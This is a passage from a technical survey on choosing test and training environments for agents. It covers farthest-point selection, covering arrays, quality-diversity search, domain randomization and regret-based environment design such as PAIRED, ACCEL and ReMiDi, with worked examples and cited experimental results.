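Li, Varakantham and Li used this distance to choose training levels, favouring those farthest from their nearest neighbour in the stored set. They compared this approach with a leading method that chose levels by estimated regret. In mazes, agents trained on levels chosen only for variety did at least as well as the regret method's agents on hand-designed test levels, and with the walking robot they did better in five of six test environments. Choosing levels by both variety and regret worked best. This is good evidence that behavioural variety helps training, but it doesn't show that results in a varied test set predict results elsewhere.

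A tester who chooses levels by behavioural distance has to run the agent in every candidate level first, so the method saves no runs. It can still save work if people have to read and grade the transcripts, or if runs of an older agent can guide the choice of levels for a new one.

Measuring distance by the agent's behaviour can also hide the failure the tester is looking for. Suppose the email assistant doesn't notice the outside address in level B and sends everyone the same summary as in level A. Its behaviour in the two levels is then almost identical, so they look close. The ideal distance for the smoothness bound would be the difference in failure rates, but the tester doesn't know those rates before testing.

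### Farthest-point selection

Once the tester has settled on a distance, *farthest-point selection* is a simple way to spread out a test set:

1. Collect a pool of candidate levels and pick any one of them.
2. For every other level, find the distance to the nearest level already picked.
3. Pick the level for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test budget runs out.

The largest distance left at the end is the covering radius r, the same r as in the smoothness bound. For example, suppose five levels differ only in how many times a customer presses the agent for confidential prices: 0, 3, 5, 7 or 10. If the tester starts from 5, the levels with 0 and 10 are equally far away, and the tester picks 0. If the tester can use only two levels, r is 5, because the level with 10 requests is five away from its nearest pick. The best pair would have been 3 and 7, with an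 r of 3. If the tester can use three levels, they add 10 and r falls to 2, the lowest possible with any three of these levels.

The procedure can miss the best choice, but its radius is never more than twice the best possible one. To see why, suppose it has picked k levels and the radius is r. Some level in the pool is at least r from all k picks. Each pick was also at least r from all earlier picks, because the procedure always picks the level farthest from those already chosen, and that distance never grows as picks are added. The pool therefore contains k + 1 levels that are all at least r apart.

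Now take the best choice of k levels, with radius R. Each of the k + 1 levels lies within R of one of these k, so at least two of the k + 1 lie within R of the same one. Those two are at most 2R apart and at least r apart, so r ≤ 2R. The term L·r in the smoothness bound is therefore at most twice what the best choice would give.

The proof relies on the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour through a third point. Ordinary distances between parameters and the Wasserstein distance both obey this rule. One minus the cosine of the angle between two text embeddings, a popular distance, sometimes breaks it, but the angle itself always obeys it.

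The guarantee covers only levels in the pool. The procedure also picks odd levels early, including garbled ones, because they are far from everything else, so testers need to check the candidates first. When Zhang and colleagues generated environments from 100 themes, only 65 passed automatic checks that the environment ran, produced valid levels and gave a stronger model higher rewards than a weaker one.

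### Covering arrays

Distances help less when most parameters are switches or choices from a list, because the smoothness bound then needs a separate test for almost every combination. Software testers often instead use a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. There are 34 valid configurations, but nine tests are enough to include every valid pair of values.

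Each test contains only one combination of values for any given group of factors. To cover all pairs, the tester therefore needs at least as many tests as there are combinations of values for the two factors that have the most values.

In a study described in a later section, the UK AI Security Institute varied twelve factors. Three of them had 8 values each, one had 6, two had 5, one had 3 and five had 2.

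| What the tests must include | Smallest number of tests it could take |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| Every triple | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 |
| Every combination of four | 3,072 |
| Every combination of six | 76,800 |
| Every combination of all twelve | 7,372,800 |

Here, 64 tests are enough to cover all pairs and 512 to cover all triples, although a lower limit can't always be reached. The tests can be taken from known *orthogonal arrays*, in which every combination of values for any two factors (or any three, for triples) appears equally often. These arrays handle up to nine eight-valued factors in 64 tests for pairs, and up to ten in 512 tests for triples. Merging some of a column's eight values makes it fit a factor with six, five or three values, and one eight-valued column can serve several on/off factors at once. If each test is run ten times, one run after another at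 a minute each, covering all pairs would take about 11 hours and all triples about three and a half days. Running every combination of all the factors ten times would take 140 years.

Adding factors also requires few extra tests. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) explains that, for a fixed t and a fixed number of values per factor, the number of tests needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Twelve parameters, which were too many for the smoothness bound, are therefore not a major obstacle here.

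Relying on so few tests requires a strong assumption that every failure depends on at most t factors and always occurs when those factors have the wrong values, whatever the values of the others. If that holds and every test in the covering array passes, then no combination will fail, including the millions that nobody ran. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing".

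### How many factors a failure involves

For ordinary software, the evidence for a small t is fairly strong. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives a two-factor example, a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Tzanakis cites a review of 15 years of US medical device recalls in which testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the defects, all triples 99% and all combinations of four 100%. The shares differ between kinds of software. Qin and colleagues cite reports from several projects in which the share was over 70% for pairs and about 90% for triples.

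Kuhn summarised six studies for NIST in which the most complicated failures involved between four and six factors. The faults arose naturally in five of the studies, and researchers planted them in the sixth. Kuhn called this evidence "certainly not conclusive", but NIST (2016) later wrote in a bulletin that neither its own researchers nor others had found a failure involving more than six factors.

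This is much less certain to hold for learned agents. In the medical device, the failure corresponds to a condition in the code that checks two quantities. Programmers write such conditions one at a time, and most are short. A language model has no comparable list of conditions, and each word it writes can depend on everything in its context. There is no obvious reason for its failures to involve at most six of the factors that a tester happened to name.

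The tester's choice of factors and values also matters. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried showed that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on a single phrase, so a covering array with three values for "wording" would probably miss the dangerous wording. Similarly, in ordinary software, a tester who tries flow volumes of 3, 5 and 10 litres would never trigger the medical device's fault.

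Agents also fail only some of the time, even in the same level, so a test set can include a dangerous combination without the tester seeing the failure. In the 64-test array, each pair of values from two eight-valued factors appears exactly once. If one of these pairs makes the agent fail in 20% of runs, running each test once will miss the failure 80% of the time, and running each test ten times will still miss it 11% of the time.

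Engineers have nevertheless used covering arrays on systems with learned parts. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) applies them to a simulated driving system that uses neural networks to recognise objects. It uses the arrays for choices such as the model of a vehicle, and combines them with a search over continuous quantities. This shows that the arrays are practical for such systems, but not how many factors their failures involve. A tester could investigate that by running an agent on a few thousand random combinations of factors, predicting its failures from single factors and pairs, and checking whether adding triples improves the predictions.

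### Measuring a set that someone chose by judgement

In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei propose counting the combinations of values that an existing test set includes. This count seems to be informative for ordinary software. Qin and colleagues compared several such measures on 295,624 test sets and found that the share of value combinations covered was a valid predictor of how well a set found faults.

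We could try this on AutoEnv, in which Zhang and colleagues assembled 36 environments and picked six for closer study, aiming for variety. They chose the six by judgement, without computing a distance, to cover six skills: navigation, memory under partial information, coping with counterintuitive rules, managing resources, recognising patterns and long-term planning.

If each skill is a factor that an environment either requires or doesn't, there are 15 pairs of skills with four possible combinations each, or 60 in total. Going by Zhang and colleagues' descriptions, the six environments cover 52 of these, or 87%. For example, none requires both navigation and long-term planning. Six environments can in principle cover all 60 combinations, but only if environments that require the right mixtures of skills exist.

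Average scores on the six environments were close to those on all 36. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 35.0% on the six and 34.0% on all 36, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.2% and 40.7%. The six may have been a worse guide to how much agents improve by learning from experience. The best of several learning methods that Zhang and colleagues tried raised DeepSeek's average on the six by 8 points, while the best method on all 36 raised the average by only 3 points. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the full set, but the larger experiment also used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fewer methods, so the cause is unclear.

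### Quality-diversity search

All of these methods choose from levels or factor values that someone has already listed. *Quality-diversity search* creates new levels and keeps those that make the agent behave in new ways. The tester chooses a few features to vary, such as how long the agent takes, and divides their values into a grid of cells. The search then generates levels, runs the agent in each and places the level in the cell that matches the result. If that cell already holds a level, the search keeps whichever of the two scores better on a separate measure of quality. It makes more levels by altering those it has kept.

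Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, reduced the number of times this search has to run the agent by training a neural network to predict what the agent would do in a new level. The search explores many levels using the predictions, runs the agent only in a selection of the promising ones, and uses the results to improve the network. In one experiment, a trained agent had to find its way through mazes. The features were the number of walls and the average length of the agent's path, and the quality measure was whether the maze had a solution. In a second experiment, a planning program played levels of the video game *Super Mario*.

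The method filled 40% of the cells for mazes and 30% for Mario. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill, so it may have found a larger share of the possible behaviours. In mazes, the method needed about 34,000 evaluations to match what the ordinary search achieved with 100,000. Generating levels at random did far worse than either, and in Mario it filled almost none of the grid because the random levels were too alike.

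The mazes the search found also show that a maze's appearance, such as its number of walls, predicts difficulty poorly. Bhatt and colleagues had picked an agent that always reached the goal in three standard test mazes. This agent solved a cluttered maze full of dead ends, but in a maze with very few walls it got stuck in the top half and ran out of time.

The number of runs makes the method hard to apply to language-model agents. The maze experiments used 34,000 evaluations of 50 attempts each, or about 1.7 million runs. If each run took a minute, doing them one after another would take more than three years. Better predictions would reduce the number of runs, but behaviour is hard to predict. In mazes, the network's estimate of the agent's path length was off by an average of 97 steps on a scale that ended at 648. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that one reason is that small changes to an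 environment can matter a lot. If a jump in Mario is barely possible, removing a single block might let the player succeed at the first try instead of after many.

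## Drawing environments at random (domain randomization)

In Bhatt and colleagues' experiments, randomly generated levels were too similar to elicit most kinds of behaviour. Random drawing is still a standard method in robotics because it takes little computation and needs no measure of distance between environments. How well it works depends on what the designer allows to vary.

### The procedure and what it optimises

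*Domain randomization* means drawing levels at random from a fixed distribution, for training or testing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which parameters of the environment will vary.
2. Give each parameter a range, and usually make every value in it equally likely.
3. Draw a value for each parameter, which produces one level.
4. Run the agent in that level. In training, use the reward to adjust its policy.
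5. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

In training, this procedure pushes up the agent's average return,

J(π) = E[V(π, θ)], with θ drawn from p

where V(π, θ) is the return that policy π earns in level θ, and p is the distribution the designer chose. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* gives an objective of the same form for general agents. In testing, the average over the drawn levels estimates the same quantity for a fixed policy. The limits for random samples then hold for p, and they hold for real use only as far as p resembles it.

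An average gives rare levels very little weight. Suppose an agent always fails in one kind of level, which makes up one draw in 1,000. Fixing that failure completely would raise the average success rate by 0.1 percentage points. A change that adds 0.2 points in every other level would raise the average about twice as much, even if the agent kept failing in the rare ones. Extreme combinations of parameters are also rare. If the designer draws each parameter independently and evenly, three particular parameters will all land in the top tenth of their ranges only once in 1,000 draws. A later section covers cases where only such rare levels separate the intended goal from a similar one.

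### Origin in robotics

Training a robot on real hardware is slow and can damage it, so researchers prefer simulators, but simulated images differ from what a real camera records. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, proposed making the simulator so varied that reality would look like one more variation. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single image. For every training image, they drew new object positions, new lighting and a slightly different camera view, and added up to ten other objects as distractions. They also drew a new plain colour, gradient or checkerboard for each surface, without trying to make it realistic.

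On 480 photographs of a real table, the network's error averaged about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. This result depended on variety, since accuracy dropped sharply when the team used fewer than 1,000 different surface patterns.

Tobin and colleagues set their ranges by hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) automated that step. Training started in a single simulated environment that matched measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the program picked one parameter, set it to the upper or lower limit of its current range, drew the others at random and recorded how well the policy did. Once it had enough results for that limit, it averaged them. It moved the limit outward by a fixed step if the average was above a high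 threshold, and inward if the average was below a low one.

The parameters included friction, the cube's size and mass, motor delays, sensor noise and, for the cameras, lighting and materials. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

The team compared this method with hand-set ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to up to 50 requested positions in a row. The table gives the average number of successes. The first two policies trained for the same time with the same computing power.

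| How the training ranges were set | In simulation (500 trials) | On the real hand (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, with much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated trials drew their levels from hand-set ranges, so they were an ordinary random test. The first policy did slightly better than the second in simulation, but the second did about five times as well as the first on the real hand. Running more simulated trials would only have given a more precise average over those ranges, which was the wrong average for predicting performance on the real hand.

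With the Rubik's cube itself, conventional software worked out the moves and the policy had to carry them out. In ten trials, the best policy completed a full scramble of 26 face turns 20% of the time and the first half of it 60% of the time. A policy trained with hand-set ranges never got halfway. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to read the angles from camera images, the best policy's success rate fell to 0% for the full scramble and 20% for the first half.

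The widening procedure can also serve as a test. Akkaya and colleagues ran it on the finished hand-set policy without further training and recorded how wide the ranges became before they stopped changing. In the block task, the second policy in the table had reached ranges at least 1.6 times as wide as these, by geometric average. For a tester, the ranges are more informative than a single score because they describe a region in which the agent copes. They are still not a worst-case bound, because the procedure pushes one parameter to its limit at a time and averages over the rest, so it can miss a bad combination of several extreme values.

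### How many training levels agents needed

Two studies from OpenAI measured how many levels an agent has to train on before it does as well on new levels as on the ones it trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a random number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The team trained agents on different numbers of levels for the same number of steps, then tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. They did the same with random mazes in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

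| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, unseen levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | not tested | not tested | 98.6 | 97.7 |

The number of levels needed therefore depends heavily on the game, and it also depends on the agent. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels solved 87.6% of unseen levels, and training with an unlimited supply raised that only to 90.0%.

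*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to 16 games, together called Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and unseen levels. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several and seemed to be making progress, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

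In games with several players, the gap closed with fewer training levels. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of four games and tested them on 100 unseen levels. The gap was close to zero at around 1,000 levels in all four games. For Capture the Flag, they also rated the agents on the Elo scale used in chess. The ratings on unseen levels were 258, 773, 1,248, 1,349 and 1,369 respectively, so nearly all the improvement came from the first hundred training levels. On the one level that every agent had trained on, the rating peaked for agents trained on 100 levels and fell for those trained on more.

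McKee and colleagues warn that the number of levels is only a rough measure of variety, since levels can differ in ways that don't matter to the agent. An agent's results also depend on the other players. In a game about harvesting apples, the agents that scored highest had trained on a single level but were playing with others that had trained on 10,000. A tester who changes the map but not the other players therefore varies only part of the environment.

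A network starting from nothing needed these thousands of levels to learn a general skill instead of memorising particular levels, but a test doesn't necessarily need as many. The CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels solves about two thirds of unseen ones, so it has only about a 2% chance of solving ten random unseen levels in a row. A test of ten new levels would almost certainly reveal its weakness, while on ten of its training levels it would solve them all 94% of the time. Ten levels are too few, though, to distinguish an agent that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time.

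An agent can be almost perfect in 100 training levels and still fail in a third of new levels from the same generator, which suggests that a few environments may not be enough for training.

### Language-model agents

A language model has already learned a great deal before agent training, so the numbers from video games may not apply to it. Training on more environments still produced large gains in recent experiments. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score in four areas of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that.

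What differs between the environments seems to matter more than how many there are. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and measured the effect of each kind of variety separately. They define loss as −log of the success rate on held-out tasks, and fit

L = K·D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the amount of one kind of variety and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. A larger α means faster improvement. For new "worlds", such as a different code project or app, α was 0.44, so doubling their number removed about 26% of the reducible loss. For new tasks it was about 0.25, which corresponds to 16%. When only the random seed changed, so that the agent met new content under the same tools and rules, α was 0.07 and doubling removed just 5%.

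In their clearest comparison, He and colleagues replaced 64 training variants of one code project with eight variants of each of eight projects, and success on unseen projects rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. Drawing many random seeds in one environment therefore adds little of the variety that helped agents on unseen projects. The study covered only training, but the same may be true of test sets, such as one that varies the requests within a single mailbox.

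When there are few training tasks, spreading them over many environments can give worse results. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained 849 models on recordings of a stronger model successfully using simulated apps. With 64 to 512 training tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model did best when all the tasks came from 8 apps. From 4,096 tasks upward, 64 apps were clearly better. They suggest that concentrating on a few apps gives faster gains at first, but caution that their results come from a single way of generating data and may not hold for others.

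Training in more environments can even reduce an agent's success in unseen ones. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that also process images. Their success in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each environment contributed 256 training samples however many environments there were, so fewer samples per environment can't explain the drop.

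Randomizing a test environment affects some agents much more than others. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) compared robot agents in clean and randomized scenes. π0.5, a specialised robot policy, scored between 18.7 and 31.8 percentage points lower in the randomized scenes in every category of task. For three general-purpose models, the average change in any category was at most 8 points, and some scores rose. Scores from clean scenes would have been a fair guide to the general-purpose models' results in randomized scenes, but a poor one for π0.5.

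### Outside the ranges

A level outside the chosen ranges has zero probability of being drawn, so no number of draws will show how the agent behaves there. The method therefore depends on the designer correctly guessing what will vary in real use.

Tobin and colleagues' experiments show how much a wrong guess can increase error. When they left distracting objects out of training, the network's error on real photographs of a lone object rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but on photographs that included other objects it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. A tester who had also forgotten to include other objects would have seen only the small increase.

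Automatic widening removes only part of the guesswork, because people still choose which parameters to vary. The program in the robot-hand study could extend the range for friction, but it could not add a parameter that people had left out. Robotics engineers have an advantage here because they can measure the real system. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), they usually calibrate the simulator first so that the randomized versions cover the variation in the real world.

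Nobody can calibrate a simulated office in the same way. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization to language-model agents that use tools. It adds noise to requests and tool descriptions, offers irrelevant tools, makes tool descriptions misleading and causes temporary errors. These are all plausible problems, but none of them changes who receives an email, so an agent could cope with them all and still send the reminder about the lawsuit to the outside firm.

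Making every range very wide is not a good solution either. In the robot-hand study, policies trained on wide fixed ranges learned more slowly the wider the ranges were. In a test, wide ranges waste runs on levels that never occur in practice. Independent draws also ignore how settings go together. Companies that give an agent a payment tool are probably more likely to require approval for its actions, but a generator that draws the two settings separately will require approval equally often with and without the tool.

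Training on wide ranges can still help with situations that the training did not include. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of this, but it managed several turns of the cube in each case. They think this is because the policy has a memory and learned to adjust to the cube and hand it was given. In simulation, it turned the cube faster after some practice and slowed down again when they erased its memory. But they did not measure how often it failed with the glove on, and they could not have worked that out from its success within the training ranges.

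## Choosing environments by regret (unsupervised environment design)

Random drawing doesn't depend on the agent's performance, so it keeps producing levels the agent has already mastered. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a second program should choose the levels in response to the agent. The developer decides which parameters can vary, and the program, called the *adversary*, sets them for each level. The results depend heavily on what the adversary maximises.

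### Regret and worst return

An adversary trained to make the agent's return as low as possible learns to wall off the goal in mazes, because impossible levels lower the return most. In another experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After they removed the limit on those forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

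Regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own, avoids this problem:

Regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

As before, V is the return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In an impossible level, no policy does better than the agent, so the regret is zero.

Suppose there are three levels, and nobody can earn anything in the third.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Worst return | Highest regret |
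|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Policy P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy Q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

P and Q have the same worst return, although Q is the safer choice. An adversary that minimises return could always choose level 3, where an agent has nothing to learn. An adversary that maximises regret would choose level 2 against P, the level where P needs to improve.

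A *minimax-regret* policy is one whose highest regret over all levels is as low as possible. That lowest value is

R* = min over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

The idea comes from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 for choices in which nobody knows the probabilities.

In many tests, the result is pass or fail and a perfect agent would always pass, so the best return is 1 and regret equals the failure rate f(θ). Regret becomes useful as a separate measure when a program generates the levels and nobody has checked that each one is solvable.

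### The guarantee and its conditions

The agent and the adversary play a game in which the agent tries to lower regret and the adversary tries to raise it. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that an agent at such an equilibrium has a minimax-regret policy. Its regret is therefore at most R* in every level of the environment space, however often each level occurs in deployment.

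This is a true worst-case bound, but only under demanding conditions. Like the limits from random drawing, it covers only levels inside the environment space. The adversary also has to find the levels with the highest regret, because the agent could behave arbitrarily badly in any part of the space the adversary overlooks. The adversary needs correct estimates of regret to recognise those levels, but the best possible return is usually unknown. Training also has to reach the equilibrium, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that their theory doesn't guarantee this.

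Even when all of this holds, R* may be too high to be reassuring. Dennis and colleagues show when minimax regret ensures success. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too, because the always-successful policy's regret is smaller than the gap on every level, while failing a solvable level incurs regret of at least the gap.

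The mazes used in much of this research don't meet that condition. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward for reaching the goal as between 1 and 0.1, depending on how long the agent takes, and the reward for failing as 0. Rewards for success can therefore differ by up to 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. As a result, a policy that solves every maze very slowly can have a higher maximum regret than one that fails some of them.

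### Whether a few levels are enough

At equilibrium, the adversary may have to choose at random among several levels. If it needed only a few, those levels might seem an ideal small test set.

Suppose the agent can choose among m policies, or mix them at random. Each level has a list of m regrets, one for each policy, and a mix of levels has the weighted average of their lists. The adversary chooses the weights that maximize the smallest regret in the averaged list. This is a linear program with one constraint for each policy, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 1. It always has an optimal solution in which at most m levels have a weight above zero, so the adversary never needs more levels than there are policies.

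If P and Q are the only policies available, level 2 is enough, because both have a regret of at least 0.1 there. A third policy, R, earns 0, 1 and 0 in the three levels. R has no regret in level 2, so if it is also available, the adversary needs level 1 as well.

This limit is large for neural networks. Even an agent with no memory that picks one of three actions for each of 100 possible observations has 3^100 deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10^47. That is far more than the number of levels in many environment spaces, so the limit is no help. The adversary might still need only a few levels, but we can't conclude that from this argument.

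A short list of levels would also prove less than a tester needs. The adversary's best mix shows that no policy can have an average regret below R* in those levels, but a policy that does well in them may still do badly elsewhere. For P and Q, the best mix was level 2 alone. If someone then trained R and tested it there, it would get a perfect score despite its regret of 1 in level 1.

### PAIRED

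Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent the developer wants to train, the *antagonist* is a second agent that stands in for the best possible policy, and the *adversary* builds the levels.

1. The adversary builds a level. In a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both agents play the level several times.
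3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three networks then update.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail it. If agents get more reward for solving a level faster, the adversary does best with the easiest level that only the antagonist can solve, so the levels start easy and get harder as the protagonist improves.

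Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in mazes designed by people, including two called Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return managed 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. PAIRED was clearly better, but its agents still failed most trials in both mazes, which are solvable, and this is far from the behaviour that the equilibrium theory describes.

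One weakness is that the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents fail in a solvable level, the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret may be close to 1. The proof of minimax regret assumes that the adversary and antagonist together make the best possible response to the protagonist. Without that assumption, Dennis and colleagues show only that at equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

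The adversary can also exploit differences between the two agents. When Jiang and colleagues tried PAIRED on a car-racing game, the adversary found tracks that suited the antagonist. The tracks became simpler as training went on, and the protagonist drove worse than an agent trained on random tracks.

### Robust prioritized level replay

Jiang and colleagues found that an adversary doesn't need to learn to build levels at all. Their method, *robust prioritized level replay*, generates levels at random and stores those with the highest estimated regret. At each step, a weighted coin toss decides between two actions:

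- *Explore:* Generate a random level, run the agent in it without training, and estimate its regret. Store the level if its score is high enough, replacing a lower-scoring one if the store is full.
- *Replay:* Draw a stored level, favouring high scores and levels not used recently. Train the agent in it and update its score.

It may seem wasteful not to train on the random levels, but training on them weakens the guarantee. If a share 1 − p of the training levels is random and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the agent's highest regret at equilibrium can exceed R* by up to

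2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training is on random levels, the extra term in the bound is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The term disappears if the agent doesn't train on random levels.

There is no antagonist, so regret has to be estimated from the agent's own record. These agents learn to predict their return as they play. One estimate, *MaxMC*, is the highest return the agent has earned in the level minus the return it predicts. Another, *positive value loss*, averages how much better the agent did than it had predicted, counting only the moments when it did better.

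In mazes, agents trained this way for 250 million steps did significantly better than PAIRED's agents after 3 billion. In car racing, Jiang and colleagues tested on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, which were too complicated for the training generator to produce. The robust version beat the older version, which also trained on random levels, despite training on only half as much data. They caution that the method depends completely on the generator, since the method can store only levels that the generator happens to produce.

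### ACCEL

In a large environment space, hard but solvable levels may be so rare that random generation hardly ever produces one. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, gets around this by editing levels that have already proved useful:

1. Start with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Train the agent in a stored level with high estimated regret.
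3. Make a few random changes to that level, such as adding a wall or moving the goal.
4. Run the agent in the edited level without training, and store it if its estimated regret is high.
5. Repeat from step 2, so that useful changes accumulate.

This search assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, which is similar to the assumption behind the smoothness bound. Here the assumption guides a search instead of supporting a bound, so if it fails, the search becomes less efficient. Caution is still needed, because one set of mazes from the experiment came from the same ancestor and looked similar from the starting point, but the agent had to go a different way in each.

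Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents in random mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any they had trained in. ACCEL's agents solved 53% and those trained with level replay solved 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents had learned to follow the wall on their left, which works in a connected maze of any size. Their success in small mazes was a good sign that they could solve large ones, because the same rule solves both.

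Agents controlling a simulated two-legged robot were less reliable. On rough ground with high stumps and wide gaps, agents trained with ACCEL solved 12% of levels, and those trained with level replay solved 1%. Some of those levels may be impossible, so we can't count every failure as regret, but regret could still be high within the training space.

### When learning stalls

Training can also reach the regret bound and still leave the agent incompetent. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* explains this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for going the wrong way. It can do no better than guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1. Regret in the ordinary mazes is never above 0.9, so choosing environments by regret keeps selecting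 the T-shaped mazes, and the agent gets little practice in the ordinary ones.

A perfect adversary therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary maze. The equilibrium needs only these two mazes, but the agent could fail every ordinary maze without exceeding the bound. An email assistant might face a similar problem if asked to "send it to Alex" in a company with two people called Alex. If the assistant can't ask which one, some regret is unavoidable, and an adversary could keep choosing that request.

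The repair, called *ReMiDi*, plays the game in rounds. After the first round, it holds the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. It then removes those levels and trains the agent on the rest, changing its behaviour only in other situations. Each round keeps the original bound and never raises the highest regret among the remaining levels.

In one experiment, the agent had to pull the right one of 64 levers. The adversary could show the agent the answer or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. Guessing when the answer is hidden gives an average regret of about 19.7. Regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible, so an agent could pull the wrong lever every time in that case and still stay within the bound of 19.7.

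Level replay with exact regret trained its agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent was always right when the answer was visible. With hidden answers, both agents succeeded about once in 64 attempts. A test set containing only the highest-regret levels would therefore have given both agents the same score, even though ReMiDi's was far more competent.

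These experiments were built to have unavoidable regret, and the problem has been less serious in earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels. That is easy with levers but would be very hard for an agent working with a company's email.

### Poor estimates of regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the usual scores pick out useful levels. They trained a simulated robot to navigate by laser distance readings and compared its success rate in 2,500 levels with those levels' scores. MaxMC was slightly higher in levels where the robot succeeded more often, the opposite of what a measure of regret should show. Positive value loss was only weakly related to how much the robot could still learn. Averaged over training, the agents already succeeded 84% to 97% of the time in the levels that level replay and ACCEL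 had stored.

Their alternative scores a level by its *learnability*,

p(1 − p)

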